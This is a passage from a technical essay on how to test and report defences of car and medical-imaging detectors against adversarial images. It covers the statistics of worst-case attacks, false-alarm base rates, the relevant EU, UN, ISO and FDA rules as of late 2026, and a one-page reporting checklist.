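Here $a$ is the attacker's choice, $c$ is everything the attacker can't control, and $S$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attacker chooses the design and usually the street and time of day. The approaching car's exact speed and position are left to chance.

The tester should choose the worst-case attack using only what the attacker could find out. Suppose poster A succeeds 80% of the time on a public model and 20% on the product, while poster B succeeds 60% of the time on the public model and 50% on the product. An attacker who can rent the car and try both posters will use B and succeed 50% of the time, but one who has only the public model will use A and succeed 20% of the time. For a black-box specification, the tester should therefore choose the poster that does best on the public model and report its success rate on the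 product. The mean over attacks is still useful during development for checking whether one version of a defence is generally better than the last.

However, the worst of many noisy results tends to make a defence look weaker than it is. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and each is run 30 times, the highest measured rate will average 21%, because some attacks will do better than others by luck. Adding more attacks of the same strength makes the defence look even worse, although it hasn't changed. The minimum AP over many attacks is biased low for the same reason.

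The cure is to measure twice. The tester uses the first runs to find the most successful attack, then runs that attack again in new scenes and reports only the new result. Another option is to divide the 5% by the number of attacks. If each of 20 attacks fails in 300 independent runs, the limit becomes

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{20}\right)^{1/300}\approx 2.0\%$$

and the tester can say with 95% confidence that all 20 are below it.

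Luck makes the most damaging attack in a test look stronger than it is, but if a stronger attack exists that nobody tried, the defence looks better than it is. These two errors don't cancel. Repeating each attack more times reduces the first error, but only more skilful attackers can reduce the second.

### One bad frame in 100,000

Almost every frame that a car processes is free of attacks, so a defence has far more chances to do harm than good. It may mask part of a real pedestrian, for instance, or leave a black square that the detector reports as an object. Suppose it causes an error in one frame in 100,000. At 30 frames per second, that is

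$$\frac{100{,}000}{30}\approx 3{,}333\ \text{seconds}\approx 56\ \text{minutes}$$

between errors. Ten thousand cars driving for an hour a day would have about 10,800 errors daily.

A tracker would ignore most single-frame errors, so they would not make the car brake. But errors tend to come in bursts, since the shadow or billboard that causes one stays in view. If each burst lasts 15 frames, or half a second, the same error rate means one burst every 14 hours. Bursts are less frequent than isolated errors would be, but each is long enough to start a track in software such as Apollo. The frame-level rate is the same in both cases, so a tester should report the number of bursts per hour, their length, and how many led the car to do something wrong.

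To support a claim of at most one wrongful stop per 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 hours of driving without one. Recorded footage from an existing fleet can supply much of that because nobody has to stage an attack, but it can't show how the car's own braking would have changed the scene.

A defence can work and still not be worth using, as an example with invented figures shows. In this example, a fleet of 10,000 cars drives a total of 3.65 million hours a year and passes attackers' posters 1,000 times. Without a defence, half of these encounters cause a false stop. A defence cuts the rate to 5%, which prevents 450 false stops a year. If the defence also causes one false stop per 10,000 hours of driving, it adds 365, leaving 85 fewer overall. If it causes one per 5,000 hours, it adds 730, and the fleet would be safer without it, assuming that all the stops are equally dangerous.

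### Alarms about rare events

A model that flags altered scans faces the same problem. Let $q$ be the share of scans that someone has altered, $s$ the model's sensitivity and $f$ its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged scan really is altered is

$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{sq}{sq+f(1-q)}$$

With one altered scan in 100,000, a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, this is

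$$\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.01\times 0.99999}\approx 0.001$$

so about one alarm in 1,000 is right. A hospital that makes 100,000 scans a year would expect one altered scan and 1,000 false alarms, or about four every working day. If each takes a radiologist five minutes, that is 83 hours of work a year. The greater danger is that after several hundred false alarms, staff will dismiss the real one.

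Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Confirming that rate would take around 300,000 unaltered scans, each from a different patient, with no alarms. Papers usually report the accuracy of these models on test sets in which half of the images are altered. On such a set, 99% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

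The true value of $q$ is unknown, because nobody has documented an attack on a real patient's scan, and it could change suddenly. If a hospital discovered an intruder in its image store and suspected that one scan in 100 was altered, it could expect half of the same model's alarms to be right. A hospital might therefore keep the model switched off, or use its alarms only to trigger an automatic comparison with a protected copy, and ask radiologists to review them after a break-in. The break-even calculation for the defended lesion detector, which needed attacks on about 9% of scans, also depends on an unknown attack rate, so a hospital might likewise wait for evidence of a break-in before relying on that detector.

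### What the rules require

None of the main rules for cars and medical devices prescribes a test with adversarial images or a success rate that attacks must stay below. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, and not directly to cars | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
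| UN Regulation 155 | In force; covers all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024 | A system for managing cyber risks, and "appropriate and sufficient" testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; voluntary | A reasoned case that the AI in a vehicle is safe |
| US guidance on device cybersecurity | Final; recommendations, with some duties in statute | A threat model, vulnerability tests and penetration tests |
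| US guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft from January 2025; not binding | Evidence on performance and risks over the device's life |

Article 15 is the part of the EU AI Act closest to this subject. Its fifth paragraph requires developers of high-risk systems to include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples", which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't define what is appropriate, and its second paragraph only tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help the people who still have to write the standards and benchmarks.

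Those standards are late, which is one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A model of device already on sale by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

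Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which are on a separate list in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under vehicle law. Until it writes those rules, carmakers have no date from which they must meet Article 15.

Medical devices are in Section A, where Article 15 does apply. However, the Commission has proposed moving them to Section B, which would exempt them from the high-risk requirements unless a later act restored some, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove AI requirements that duplicate device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the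 full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states' governments. Even without this reform, the July regulation lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where device law already gives equal protection. Manufacturers planning for 2028 should therefore allow for the possibility that both the date and the requirements could change.

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to assess cyber risks, reduce them and test the protections before an authority approves the vehicle type. The threats listed in its annex mostly concern networks, software updates and electronics. The listed threat closest to a sticker attack is manipulation of the data a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. But the carmaker must also consider "any other relevant risk", and false signs are hard to rule out after the road tests described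 earlier. The regulation leaves the choice of tests to the carmaker and the approval authority.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals more with safety than with attackers. A manufacturer that follows it sets safety requirements for each AI component, gathers evidence that the component meets them, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer also chooses the numerical targets.

**Rules for medical devices in the US.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on device cybersecurity in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The law also requires makers of connected devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The guidance recommends tests that include feeding the software malformed inputs and hiring people to try to break in. These tests could reveal that an intruder can replace a scan, but they would probably miss adversarial noise, because a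 scan with faint noise is still a valid file.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to consider. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so a final version may follow.

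The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) may be more useful to someone maintaining a defence. It explains how a manufacturer can get certain changes to an AI-enabled device authorised in advance. A developer who expects to retrain a lesion detector as new attacks appear could propose the retraining in the plan, along with the attack tests that every retrained version must pass.

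Approval under any of these rules therefore doesn't show that anyone has attacked the detector with realistic images. The developer has to set the pass mark, preferably in writing before the first test run. For the false stop sign, a defence might pass if the best adaptive poster makes the car brake on fewer than 5% of streets, using the 95% upper confidence limit, and the defence causes no more than one wrongful stop per 10,000 hours. Meeting the first condition requires testing on at least 59 different streets, even if no poster ever works.

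### A one-page reporting list

The tester should state the main result in one sentence, like this invented example: "Against an attacker who knew the defence but not the detector's weights, the best of 300 poster designs made the car brake on 4 of 60 new streets (7%, upper limit 15%), compared with none for an ordinary poster." This defence fails the pass mark above. The rest of the page should let a reader check how the tester got the result.

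| Item | What to report | Reason to doubt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Goal, definition of success, knowledge of the detector and the defence, access, and what is out of scope | The only description is "black-box" or "white-box" |
| Attacks | Methods and dates, substitute models, number of designs tried, how the tester chose among them, and a harmless control of the same size | Every attack is old, or the defence trained on the same designs |
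| Naturalness evidence | Ratings from people, with controls and the full spread, for the same images that produced the success rates; for scans, judgements by radiologists | The evidence is a small norm or a few chosen pictures |
| Scenes | Conditions covered, success rate in each, and the number of different signs, streets or patients | There is only an average, or all the frames come from one video |
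| Clean cost | Missed objects and false detections at the deployed threshold, with and without the defence; false alarms per hour or per 1,000 scans; slowest processing time | The report gives only AP, or only the average speed |
| Adaptive test | Who built the attack, what they knew, what they tried and for how long, and whether the defence was final by then | Only the defence's developers attacked it, or bigger patches did no better than small ones |
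| System-level result | Share of whole drives or readings that ended in the wrong action, with speeds and braking, or the radiologists' findings; the same figures without an attack | Success means a missed box in a single frame |
| Uncertainty | Counts behind every percentage, the unit counted, 95% limits, a fresh run of the worst attack, and the number of defence versions tested | Percentages appear without counts, or repeat runs count as separate tests |
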